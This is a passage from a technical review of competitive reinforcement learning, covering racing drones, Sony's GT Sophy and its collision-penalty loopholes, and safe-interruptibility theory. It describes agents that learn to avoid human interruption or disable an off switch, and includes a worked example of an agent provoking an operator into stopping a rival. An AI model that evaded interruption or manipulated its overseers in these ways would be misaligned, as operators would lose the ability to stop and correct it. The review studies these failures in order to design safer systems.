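The real league-trained drones mostly stayed in the air, completing every race when two or three flew together and an average of 91 percent of the distance when four did. They also raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the drone always finished, while Schaepper completed an average of 53 percent of the distance. In four races against three drones, he averaged 58 percent and the drones averaged 92 percent.

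Schaepper finished all ten of his solo runs, so racing the drones evidently made him more likely to crash. Geles and colleagues found that he usually fell behind and then took more risks to catch up, hitting gates or losing control. Schaepper said much the same and added that a tight group of drones was hard to overtake.

Schaepper's crashes helped the drones, but the drones don't appear to have forced them. Flying fast would help a drone win even on an empty track, so pressuring a rival with speed is ordinary competition. Schaepper and a drone made contact only once, in a one-against-one race. A tight group of drones might have blocked him, but their reward gave them no reason to cooperate against a human, and drones following similar fast paths would fly close together anyway.

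The drones could in principle harm a rival without touching it, because their propellers push down air that disturbs any drone flying below. Geles and colleagues included this effect in training. In a separate test with two drones circling one above the other, the lower one learned to speed up and get ahead of the disturbed air. The upper drone could not see the lower one, so the test does not show whether drones would use this effect against a rival.

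### What keeps a block from becoming a crash

Both groups report that competition produced blocking, though neither counted the blocks. Pasumarti and colleagues describe one block that ended in a crash. Geles and colleagues list blocking among the behaviours their drones learned, but the manoeuvre they analyse in detail is an overtake in which the drone kept a safe distance. They found that the part of the network that estimates future reward assigned low values to the paths where rivals were about to fly. A drone that can anticipate a rival's path could either avoid the rival or get in its way.

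The two sets of drones also responded differently to pressure. Pasumarti's flew faster while a rival was still racing, whereas Geles and colleagues say theirs kept the same safety margins whether they were ahead or behind. The rewards may explain this better than the league or the penalty for closeness. Being ahead could more than triple a lap's reward in the first study but added only a few percent in the second, so the drones in the second study had little to gain from a rival's crash even without the penalty.

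Geles and colleagues varied the proximity coefficient λ in races between league-trained drones and copies of themselves. Higher values made the drones slower but safer, a trade-off that also arises with collision penalties in car racing. At the chosen value, the drones completed over 89 percent of the race. But λ controls only how much a drone's speed adds to the penalties. Even with λ at zero, the formula would deduct a full point per step at the point of collision. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the drones would fly without a penalty for closeness.

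The evidence for opponent variety is stronger, because Geles and colleagues compared training methods within one simulator. It also bears indirectly on forcing. When all the drones in a race are copies of one policy, any gate crash the policy forces on a rival counts among its own crashes. League-trained drones had the lowest rates of every type of crash in these races, so either they rarely pushed each other into gates or they had become good at avoiding being pushed.

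The league's variety was limited, though, because none of its members had trained specifically to beat the learner, as the exploiters in some other leagues do. The single-agent policies were dangerous because they ignored other drones, and the independently trained ones had learned to coexist with their partners. KataGo also performed well until researchers trained an opponent against it, so a drone that is safe among careless rivals may still be vulnerable to one that has learned to make it crash.

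To separate the causes, researchers could train drones with each reward, varying whether there is a league and whether closeness is penalized, in every combination. They would also need to count how often rivals hit a gate just after being blocked, and how often the same rivals hit one when no other drone is nearby. They could start counting with the motion-capture recordings that Geles and colleagues have published of their real races.

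## Gran Turismo Sophy: collisions, blocking and race stewards

The racing drones in both studies trained with a penalty for contact. Sony AI has compared agents trained with and without such penalties in *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic car-racing simulator for the PlayStation 4. During development, some versions of its agent, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), rammed rivals out of the way. Races in the game can also have human referees, who can order a penalty that slows a car down.

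### A reward for gaining ground

Ten times a second, Gran Turismo Sophy chooses how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to steer. Its main reward is for progress in metres along the centre line of the track, and it loses points for leaving the track or hitting a wall (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*).

With only this reward, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it. That earned plenty of progress without the risk of a collision while overtaking. The researchers therefore added a passing reward. Let d(i) be the distance in metres to rival *i* along the track, positive if the rival is ahead and negative if it is behind. At each step, the agent receives

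passing reward = sum over nearby rivals of [d(i) before the step – d(i) after the step]

where "nearby" means no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. The reward is symmetric, so the agent loses as much when a rival gains a metre on it as it earns by gaining a metre on the rival. An agent therefore can't collect points by repeatedly letting a rival past and overtaking it again. The symmetry also encourages the agent to defend its position.

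The passing reward is competitive because it depends only on the gap between the cars. If a rival 10 metres ahead spins and ends up 20 metres behind, the agent earns 30 points before weighting, whether the rival made a mistake or the agent hit it. Once the rival is more than 20 metres behind, it stops affecting the reward unless it catches up.

Sony could not drop the passing reward without making its agents less competitive. Each race is between two teams of four cars. The cars score 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last, so a tie gives each team 19.5 points. In one test, removing the passing reward lowered the agents' team score from 19.73 to 14.88.

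In competition, human stewards review incidents as they happen and decide whether to penalize anyone. The game then forces a penalized car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones for the duration of the penalty. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of Sony's three tracks, cars can exceed 300 km/h. A car that would otherwise be going 300 km/h loses about 56 metres for every second it spends at 100 km/h. A penalty therefore interrupts the penalized driver's race and benefits the other drivers.

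The rules tolerate a little accidental contact and leave much to the judgement of stewards, who consider the context of a collision, including its effect on the cars involved. GT Sophy received information from the game about when it had touched another car, but not about whether the contact deserved a penalty.

### The week before the race

Sony arranged for four GT Sophy cars to race four of the world's best players on 2 July 2021. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), researchers tested the latest agents just over a week before the race against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents crashed into opponents to push them aside and blocked too aggressively when opponents tried to pass. The researchers were told that officials would throw the agents out of the real event for poor sportsmanship.

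In the remaining week, the researchers changed the collision penalties and other training settings, trained a new batch of agents and tested them to find the best. Wurman and colleagues report that training an agent to drive in traffic took 7 to 12 days, so there was probably time for only one attempt.

The human team won the July event 86–70. Stewards gave the agents two collision infractions and one warning, and gave the humans one infraction. After more improvements, GT Sophy won a rematch in October 104–52. On Sarthe, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Each event had only three races, so these counts are weak evidence of whether the agents drove more cleanly than people, but they show that the agents sometimes broke the rules while staying in the race.

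Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the agents in the failed test as crashing into opponents "on purpose". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the agents had learned to make contact in ways their reward did not penalize. Neither account gives the number of collisions or how many places the agents gained from them, so the evidence for the test race is the judgement of expert drivers, though Sony later ran controlled experiments on the penalties.

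### Three ways to penalize a collision

The researchers' first design deducted a fixed amount for any contact:

any-collision penalty = –1 if the agent touches another car, and 0 otherwise

The researchers set the weight of this penalty by hand, as they did for every other part of the reward. In early tests, agents with the penalty sometimes braked around opponents or gave way when opponents approached. To see the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with a very large penalty. It pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

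An agent loses the same amount whoever causes a collision, so it has a reason to avoid any car that might hit it. Human drivers could take advantage of this. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) reports that some agents timidly moved aside when a human lunged at them from a safe distance, which they had never encountered while racing other programs. Here the human forced the agent to give way, much as Heron's program did to its opponents in the simulated dogfights by flying straight at them.

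The second design was meant to penalize the agent only for collisions it caused. The researchers considered training a classifier to decide which car was to blame, but they had too few labelled collisions. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. Sony AI says that under every version of these rules, agents found loopholes that let them hit an opponent without a penalty. Such loopholes caused the trouble in the test race.

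Sony doesn't describe the loopholes, so this example is hypothetical. If a rule blamed whichever car was behind at the moment of contact, an agent could pull half a length ahead and steer into its rival without losing any points. It would also earn the passing reward for any ground the rival then lost. In the inequality from the first section, a loophole removes the penalty from the right-hand side and leaves the gains on the left unchanged.

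The final design combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for the worst kinds. One of these covers running into the car ahead:

rear-end penalty = –[sum over rivals of c(i) · a(i) · |v – v(i)|²]

Here c(i) is 1 if the agent is touching rival *i*, a(i) is 1 if that rival is ahead, and v and v(i) are the velocities of the two cars. Because the formula squares the difference in velocity, doubling that difference quadruples the penalty, and a light tap brings only a small penalty.

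The other, which the researchers used only on Sarthe, is a fixed penalty for "unsporting" collisions. It applies if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a rival on a straight, or collides in a curve, unless the rival ran into it from behind. Wurman and colleagues added it because raising the penalty that applies to all collisions had made agents very timid on this fast track.

The small penalty applies regardless of blame, so an agent can't avoid it by making a collision look like someone else's fault. The larger penalties depend on rules that might have gaps, but an agent that found a gap would still receive the small penalty for the contact.

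### Close racing without contact

These penalties don't apply to blocking without contact, which the passing reward encourages. Wurman and colleagues observed that GT Sophy could block, and could disrupt the slipstream of a following car. The slipstream is the wake behind a car, where another car meets less air resistance and can build up speed to overtake. Denying a rival this advantage is more than ordinary fast driving, because it would be pointless on an empty track, but it slows the rival rather than making it crash. The researchers don't report how often the agents blocked or disrupted a slipstream.

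The penalty for any collision had made early agents too cautious, but the final agents raced closely even with the penalty in place. Sony AI credits better training opponents and greater skill at driving around other cars. Part of that skill came from better information about those cars. One early version measured the distance to other cars along a set of imaginary rays, which could miss a car between two rays and didn't directly show how fast a car was moving. The final version received each nearby car's position, velocity and acceleration. An agent that can predict where a rival is going can drive closer with less risk of a collision, so the same penalty discourages close racing less.

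The agents' good behaviour at the events came partly from the reward and partly from human selection. The researchers saved thousands of policies during training and filtered them automatically by speed, collisions and other measures. A committee then chose a small group to race against one another. The best of these raced against test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice.

Choosing a policy for the start at Sarthe was especially difficult because eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight series of bends. A group of GT Sophy cars could get through fairly smoothly, but races with humans always began with a lot of bumping. In October, the researchers used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver in the first bends, slid off the track and fell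 to last place, before recovering to win the race.

### Removing the penalties

Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties by training new agents without some or all of them. Teams of these agents raced teams of the October version of GT Sophy on Sarthe, and each agent was tested in ten seven-lap races. The researchers recorded the team score and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough indication of contact that might earn a penalty.

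Some agents trained without the any-collision penalty, and others with no collision penalties. The agents became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The paper plots the results for individual agents and gives no averages. The plot's scale runs to 120 questionable collisions, compared with 50 in a similar plot for agents trained against different opponents, which suggests that the penalties had a larger effect than the choice of opponents.

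This ablation is better evidence than the test race, because the agents differed in a known part of their reward. It shows that the penalties reduce contact, but not how much of the extra contact without them was a tactic, since an agent that isn't penalized for collisions also has little reason to leave room for other cars.

Researchers could separate deliberate from careless contact by also removing the passing reward and counting collisions again. Contact that agents had learned to use to set rivals back should then become rarer, while careless contact should not. Sony trained agents without the passing reward but reports only their team scores. The test would still miss some deliberate contact, because shoving a slow car out of the way also lets an agent make faster progress.

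### Why aggressive opponents produced timid agents

In another experiment, the researchers kept the penalties and changed the training opponents. One group of agents trained against the standard mix of the game's built-in drivers and earlier agents that behaved fairly well. A second group trained only against the built-in drivers, and a third only against earlier agents that tended to cause accidents. The researchers trained five agents from scratch in each group, then raced them against the October GT Sophy.

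Agents from the standard population had the best team scores and the fewest collisions. Those trained only against the built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions. Sony AI attributes this to the built-in drivers' lack of variety, which left the agents unprepared for other opponents. If so, many of these collisions were misjudgements rather than attempts to push a rival aside.

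If GT Sophy had trained only against copies of itself, it would have had a similar problem. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has never seen this can run into the back of the human's car.

Agents that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and so raced poorly. Sony compares this to "learned helplessness", a term from psychology for giving up after repeated, uncontrollable bad experiences. To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to overtake earns 3 points on average, not counting collisions, and that a collision loses 10 points. If one attempt in ten ends in a collision, an attempt is worth 3 − 1 = 2 points on average. If aggressive opponents raise the share to four in ten, it is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the agent does better by staying back.

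The agent is right to be cautious around the opponents it trained with, but it mistakenly treats well-behaved rivals the same way. A penalty that ignores blame makes this worse, because the agent is penalized for its opponents' aggression as well as its own. Training among opponents that ram therefore doesn't necessarily produce agents that ram, and in this experiment it produced agents that were easy to beat.

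### Sony's work since 2022

Sony released GT Sophy in *Gran Turismo 7* in February 2023 and made it a permanent feature that November. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025. Sony AI says it trained the March 2025 version to be more sportsmanlike, but its retrospective includes no collision figures for any released version.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of the reward for a later version of GT Sophy. Sony still combined two collision penalties. One depends on an estimate of who was at fault and grows with the square of the difference in velocity, and the other applies to any collision, regardless of fault.

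The same study tested whether a language model could write a reward function from a short instruction to win races while obeying the rules and maintaining good sportsmanship. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the functions, and the researchers trained agents on them. Other models helped compare the agents, and one of the researchers gave feedback on the best agent in each of four rounds. In all ten runs, the final agent stayed within set limits on time spent touching other cars and time off the track. Three of these agents had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy.

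When a language model gave the feedback instead, only three of ten runs met the limits. Every reward function the researchers examined in the main experiment already discouraged collisions in some way. Much of the difficulty was in balancing the collision penalty against the rest of the reward.

Ma and colleagues set the limits at the worst values they measured among five GT Sophy agents. They use collision time as a stand-in for sportsmanship, but it is a crude measure because a rammed car can accumulate as much of it as the car that hit it, and a dangerous block without contact adds none. The agents also raced only against the built-in drivers, with no stewards.

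In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025), Lee, Seno and colleagues trained an agent to race using camera images from its own car, without exact data on rivals. The agent spent more time in collisions than either GT Sophy or a human champion. The researchers say GT Sophy's precise information helped it avoid collisions at the first corner. This fits Sony's earlier explanation that agents race more cleanly when they know more about the cars around them, and is another reason not to treat every collision as a tactic.

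### Getting a rival penalized

Wurman and colleagues note that in racing, unlike in chess or Go, one player's poor choice can get another player penalized. If a driver brakes too early and the car behind runs into it, the stewards may penalize the car behind. The researchers use this to explain why self-play prepared their agents badly for humans. But such penalties also make a forcing tactic possible, in which a driver brakes early on purpose so that the stewards slow its rival down.

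GT Sophy could not have learned to use the stewards in this way, because no steward took part in its training. Stewards and test drivers judged finished agents, and their judgments affected which policies the researchers chose and how they designed the reward, but their rulings never became rewards or penalties during training. The inputs the researchers list include rivals' positions and movements, but not penalties they have yet to serve. The any-collision penalty also reduced the agent's reward when it was hit from behind.

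Even with stewards in training, the delay before a rival served its penalty would have made the tactic hard to learn. GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 at ten steps a second, so ground gained 10 seconds later counted for about 35 percent of its full value, and ground gained a minute later for about 0.2 percent. If a rival served its penalty late in the lap, the ground gained would barely affect the agent's estimate of the value of braking early.

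Wurman and colleagues observed that GT Sophy did not take full advantage of penalties its rivals had received. It fought to pass an opponent who was about to serve one, when a human might have waited for the opponent to slow down. They also noted that GT Sophy did not learn to exploit human players' difficulty seeing behind them, because it had only practised against opponents with a full view.

Other racing research shows how rules about blame can give one car power over another. *A Hierarchical Approach for Strategic Motion Planning in Autonomous Racing* (2022) describes a rule from two driverless racing competitions: the following car is mainly responsible for avoiding a crash, but the leader must not provoke one. Its authors know of no rigorous rule for what duelling cars may do. *Hierarchical Control for Cooperative Teams in Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2022) also gives the following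 car more responsibility, and limits how often a car may change lanes on a straight so that a leader can't keep swerving to block.

A leading car can gain from such rules without breaking them. *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (2022) shows a race in which the car in front moved one lane to the left and then back to the inside of the turn, within its limit on lane changes. The car behind had to swerve because it was responsible for avoiding a collision, but it was not penalized. The leading car combined a planner with reinforcement learning, and its designers had built the rules into the planner.

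Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, come closer to showing how a car might draw a foul. They simulated a faster car trying to overtake a slower one, under a rule that lets the car in front move across to block only once. Both cars used a planner that searches through possible moves, so neither learned by trial and error. Huang and colleagues varied which cars took the rule into account, using 50 sets of starting positions. These are the results on a straight:

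| Who takes the rule into account | Rate of illegal blocking | Attacker's average final position |
|---|---|---|
| Neither car | 4% | 2.10 m behind |
| Both cars | 0% | 4.27 m ahead |
| Only the attacker | 94% | 2.10 m behind |
| Only the defender | 0% | 2.10 m behind |

When both cars' planning took the rule into account, the attacker drew one block and then changed sides, and the defender had to let it past. When only the attacker's planning did, it made the same kind of move, but the defender illegally blocked again. Including the rule in the attacker's planning raised the violation rate from 4 to 94 percent. The attacker gained nothing from these violations because the simulation had no referee to penalize the defender. With a referee, the attacker's ordinary plan for overtaking might also have got its rival penalized, even though its objective did not reward it for causing violations.

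None of these racing studies reports an agent that learned to draw penalties against rivals. This is only weak evidence that no such agent exists, and refereed sports other than racing may provide examples. The closest learned example here comes from road driving. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021) describes simulated attackers used to find faults in a car's driving. They earn a reward when the car under test has a collision, and a penalty for aggressive driving discourages them from causing crashes that are their own fault. Unlike GT Sophy, these attackers have a direct incentive to cause crashes that are the other car's fault, but a formula assigns the blame, so they don't need to learn how a human referee decides.

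## Human interruptions: what agents learn when others are stopped

GT Sophy trained without a steward, but in the two-car example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, the cars keep learning while people intervene. Bob's car learns to tailgate Adam's because Adam doesn't brake when it is right behind him. This becomes dangerous when it snows, because Adam's car is going too fast for the bends and he can't slow it down for fear of a collision.

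Bob's car prevents an interruption, and it isn't competing with Adam's. It can only go as fast as the car in front, so it would gain nothing from getting that car stopped. But nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, so it learns entirely from interruptions of another car. An agent that provoked people into stopping its rivals would have to learn the same way.

In the reversed example, Adam is malicious and could brake whenever Bob's car keeps a safe distance, so that safe driving is always slow. If the two men were competitors, Adam would be interrupting his own car to make Bob's car fail through its own actions. The saboteur here is a person, not a trained agent, but the researchers propose the same remedy for both versions of the example.

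### Ignoring the stop button

The theory began with a single agent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Trying to fetch a box is therefore worth 0.5 points on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside, even though its owner still considers the boxes outside more important.

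Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Their description of interruptions has three parts:

- The initiation function, *I*, determines whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed a button. In the two-car example, *I* is always 0 for Bob's car. For Adam's, it is 1 when the car is going fast and Bob's isn't too close.
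- The interruption policy, π(INT), controls the agent during the interruption. It might simply stop all movement.
- The probability θ(t) is the chance that the agent obeys an interruption at step *t*.

At each step, the agent follows π(INT) with probability θ(t) · *I*, and otherwise follows its own policy π. An agent that always obeyed might never learn what its other actions do in situations where people interrupt it, so θ starts below 1. It must approach 1 over time for the button to become reliable.

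An agent is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some sequence θ(t) rising to 1 gives

V*(t) – V(π, t) → 0 as t → ∞

Here V*(t) is the value of the best possible policy from step *t* onwards, and V(π, t) is the value of the agent's own policy, both calculated as if there were no more interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example of an agent that fails this test in an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action *a* earns 1 and takes it to the second state. There, *a* earns 1 again, but a person may force the agent to take *b*, which earns nothing and sends it back. Without interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 1 / (1 – 0.5) = 2, and always choosing *b* is worth 1.8. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, choosing *a*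 is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore keeps choosing *b* and never enters the second state, where a person could interrupt it.

Whether an agent behaves this way depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, the rule used in Gathering, updates its estimates as if the agent were about to take its best action, even if a person is about to force a different one. Sarsa, a related rule, replaces the maximum, max Q(s′, a′), with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. If a person often forces a bad action in some state, an agent using Sarsa learns that the state is bad, but one using Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough and that Sarsa is not. Their corrected version, Safe-Sarsa, calculates the update with an action drawn from the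 agent's own policy, whatever the person forced it to do.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Q-learning ignores an intervention that replaces the agent's action but learns from one that is part of how the environment responds to that action. They also tested four learning methods in a small grid based on one from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), where a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. Q-learning and the corrected form of Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method that adjusts whole policies according to the total reward they earn both disabled it.

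When a person stops a rival, an agent that observes only its own actions treats the stop as part of the environment. Q-learning keeps an agent from learning from its own interruptions, but not from a rival's.

### Two conditions for several agents

Safe interruptibility compares an agent with the best possible policy, but with several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Many learning methods also come with no guarantee that several agents will settle on stable behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore defined dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns each step of learning rather than the final result. It has two conditions, which must hold for any initiation function and any interruption policy:

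1. There is a sequence θ(t) that rises to 1 while the agents still reach every state, and try every action in it, infinitely often.
2. For every agent *i*, P(Q(i, t+1) = Q | Q(1, t), …, Q(m, t), s, a, θ) = P(Q(i, t+1) = Q | Q(1, t), …, Q(m, t), s, a).

In the second condition, Q(i, t) is agent *i*'s table of estimated values at step *t*, *m* is the number of agents, and *s* and *a* are the current state and action. The condition means that, given all the tables, the state and the action, the probability of any given change to agent *i*'s table does not depend on how often agents obey interruptions.

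Interruptions can still affect which of several equilibria the agents reach. They may put agents in some states more often than others, which gives the agents more practice in those states.

The researchers define a neutral learning rule to find out which rules meet the second condition. Its update formula must not depend on θ. The experiences it learns from must also be independent of θ, given the state, the agents' estimates and the joint action (the actions of all the agents together). An experience in Q-learning consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Interruptions affect which joint action the agents take, but not what reward and next state follow from it, so Q-learning is neutral. Sarsa isn't, because its experiences also include the next action, and θ affects how likely that action is.

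The first condition requires agents to go on exploring despite the interruptions. Suppose that each agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it considers best. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this schedule explores enough:

ε(t) = c / log t, θ(t) = 1 – c′ / log t

where *c* and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The schedule is extremely slow. With c′ = 1, agents still ignore about 7 percent of interruptions after a million steps, and it takes a trillion steps to halve that share. If *c* is also 1 and someone tries to interrupt two agents at every step, then after a million steps both are free and exploring on only about one step in 36,000. The researchers designed the schedule for this worst case and expect that θ could rise faster in practice.

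### Agents that see only their own actions

Joint-action learners observe what every agent does and keep a separate estimate for each joint action. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these learners satisfy both conditions if they explore enough and use a neutral rule. When a person forces one agent to brake, the others record the result of braking separately from the result of driving on.

The drawback is the size of the tables, since eight agents with five actions each have 5^8, or 390,625, joint actions in every state. Many systems therefore use independent learners, which keep estimates only for their own actions. An independent learner can't tell why the same action earns different rewards at different times, so it learns the best response to the others as they behave under interruption.

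El Mhamdi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game for two agents, *a* and *b*. They base it on the "penalty game" from earlier research, though their version has no penalty. Both agents receive the reward shown:

| | *b* plays 0 | *b* plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ***a* plays 0** | 1 | 0 |
| ***a* plays 1** | 0 | 1 |

An operator tries at every step to force *a* to play 0 and *b* to play 1. Suppose that *b* currently prefers 1. If *a* plays 0, it is rewarded only if *b* also plays 0. For that to happen, *b* must ignore the interruption, decide to explore and then happen to pick 0, which has probability

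(1 – θ) · ε / 2

With ε = 0.1, this is 5 percent when nobody obeys interruptions and 0.5 percent when θ is 0.9. So *a* learns different things about the same action depending on θ, which breaks the second condition.

With θ at 0.9, *b* plays 1 at least 90 percent of the time, so *a* learns to prefer 1. Meanwhile, *a* plays 0 at least 90 percent of the time, so *b* learns to prefer 0. Each agent has adapted to an action the other takes only because of the operator's interruptions. If the operator then leaves, *a* plays 1, *b* plays 0, and they earn almost nothing until they have relearned the game.

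### Pruning the interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this for independent learners by deleting the misleading experiences. After each step, every agent receives a signal, Θ(t), which is 1 if any agent obeyed an interruption and 0 otherwise. The agents learn only from steps where the signal is 0.

In the matching game, the remaining steps are those on which both agents chose freely. If *b* prefers 1, then *a*'s chance of being rewarded for playing 0 on these steps is ε/2, whatever θ is. The researchers prove that with pruning, a neutral rule and enough exploration, independent learners satisfy both conditions.

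Pruning discards a lot of data in large groups, because interrupting one agent removes that step for all of them. If ten agents each independently obey interruptions on 10 percent of steps, only 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, of the steps remain.

Pruning can also introduce a bias. The proof assumes that interruptions depend on the state and the agents' actions, but not on what happens next. Suppose a robot's shortcut takes it to the edge of a cliff half the time, and every step ending there counts as interrupted. After pruning, only the successful shortcuts remain, and the robot learns that the shortcut is safe. *removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* makes a similar point about deleting whole episodes that contain an interruption.

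### Is a provoked stop still worth it?

The proofs don't cover an agent that benefits from a rival's interruption. The following example is this reference's own, with invented numbers. Agents A and B each earn one point per step, and A's reward is its own points minus B's, so A's reward is 0 while both are working. On the first step of an episode, A can provoke a human operator, perhaps by swerving so that B's reaction looks dangerous. A loses *c* points by doing this. The operator then orders B to stop for the next *k* steps, so B earns *k* fewer points. The state includes the number of steps left in the stop.

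If A is an independent Q-learner and B always obeys, A's estimate of the value of provoking the operator approaches

–c + γ + γ² + … + γ^k

With k = 5, c = 2 and γ = 0.9, provoking the operator is worth –2 + 3.69 = 1.69. Not provoking the operator is worth 0, so A learns to provoke. It would stop only if c rose above 3.69.

Now suppose that A prunes. It keeps the first step, when B is still moving, and learns that provoking the operator loses it 2 points. It discards every step on which B obeys the order to stop. But θ is slightly below 1, so B occasionally ignores the order and keeps working. A keeps only these steps from the stop, and their reward is 0. A therefore learns that a stop brings no reward, and its estimate for provoking the operator falls to –2, so in this ideal case pruning removes the entire incentive.

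The result depends on B sometimes disobeying. If B always obeyed, A would have no data about the stop and would keep whatever estimates it started with. A starting value of 0 would do no harm, but designers sometimes set starting values high to encourage exploration. With a starting value of 5, A would estimate the value of provoking the operator at –2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5, and would keep doing it for a reward it never observed.

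Pruning is also sensitive to missed signals. Suppose that B obeys 99 percent of the time and that the signal misses one interrupted step in 20. Out of 10,000 steps on which the operator wants B to stop, B obeys on 9,900, and A fails to prune 495 of these. A also keeps the 100 steps on which B disobeys. B is therefore standing still on 495 of the 595 steps A learns from, or 83 percent, so A still sees most of the benefit, and provoking the operator is worth about –2 + 0.83 × 3.69 = 1.07. The definition requires θ to approach 1, and as it does, there are fewer disobedient steps to offset the missed ones.

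A could instead use minimax Q-learning, a form of joint-action learning that assumes B will always choose the action worst for A. B could still take the same actions after an order to stop, so A expects no benefit from the order and values provoking the operator at –2. A does expect a benefit if it predicts B's behaviour from experience, since B usually stands still when ordered to. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that anticipating an opponent's strategy can make an agent's choices depend on interruptions again. A also expects a benefit if the rules suspend B whatever it chooses, as the beam in Gathering does.

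Many competitive rewards arrive only at the end of a game, when the stop is over and pruning no longer applies. In the simple form of Q-learning used here, information about the final reward passes back one step at a time, so the pruned steps keep it from reaching the provocation. But many deep-learning methods credit an action with rewards from many later steps. Since pruning deletes neither the provocation nor the win, these methods could still link the two directly.

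Selection can also get around pruning. Some population methods keep the agents with the most wins, which also favours agents that happen to get their rivals stopped. Langlois and Everitt's evolutionary method, which scored policies only by total reward, learned to disable the off switch for a similar reason.

A's developer would also have to agree to discard experiences that help A win, but might have little reason to do so. Making B safely interruptible wouldn't protect it either, because B would learn as though nobody would stop it again, and so would not learn to avoid situations where A can provoke the operator into stopping it. Unlike a self-play opponent that learns to dodge, B might remain easy to exploit.

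### From tables to real systems

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove their results mathematically and report no experiments. They assume a finite number of states and actions, a separate table entry for each combination, and agents that always know the full state. For independent learners, they also assume a reliable signal of every interruption. In practice, an agent would often have to guess whether a person had stopped its rival or the rival had broken down.

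The researchers leave neural networks to future work. Changing one entry in a table doesn't affect the others, but a neural network generalizes from one situation to others. The researchers expect that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest training more often on experiences from long after the last interruption, but don't test this.

The effect of interruptions also depends on the learning method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly rather than deriving it from a table of values, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Pasumarti and colleagues trained their racing drones with PPO, a policy-gradient method.

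*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by members of the same research group, adds an adversary to the theory. In one scenario, an attacker feeds a self-driving car false traffic reports to lure it onto a forest road for an ambush. The attacker might also make the operator less willing to interrupt, for instance by adding music that encourages speeding to the car's playlist. Or the attacker might strike where the operator can't stop the car. In a small mathematical example, an agent can be interrupted in one state but not in another that the attacker makes look identical. The action that is best in the first state loses 30 points in the second, where the agent then gets stuck.

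Åslund and colleagues show that such an agent should keep acting unpredictably some of the time, which gives it a chance to escape but means it won't always take the best action. Their attacker prevents interruptions, as Bob's car does, but it is a theoretical assumption, not a trained competitor.

More recent work deals with what happens after an interruption. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained a simulated drone to reach a destination through moving air traffic. Its neural network has a memory of earlier observations, which keeps updating when a supervisor takes over and the drone makes manoeuvres the network didn't choose. The drone was more likely to collide after the network regained control. Giving the network information about the interruption helped, and the best design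 reduced these collisions by 74 percent.

The drone had no competitors, but the result suggests that a provoked stop could set a rival back by more than the time it spends stopped. It also points to a conflict between safe interruptibility and performance. Safe interruptibility requires agents not to learn from interruptions during training, but Conrad and colleagues' drone flies better because it can take interruptions into account.

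Current proposals for AI agents also favour making interruption easy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. Under its proposal, the organizations that deploy agents would decide what justifies an intervention. A low threshold for intervening catches more problems, but it may also make it easier for a competitor to get an agent stopped.

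*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes letting automated systems interrupt agents at superhuman speed, and recommends a safe way to resume work after an unwarranted interruption. Resuming quickly would make provoking an interruption less rewarding. In the example above, shortening the stop from five steps to two reduces the benefit from 3.69 to 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is less than the 2 the agent gives up to provoke the stop.

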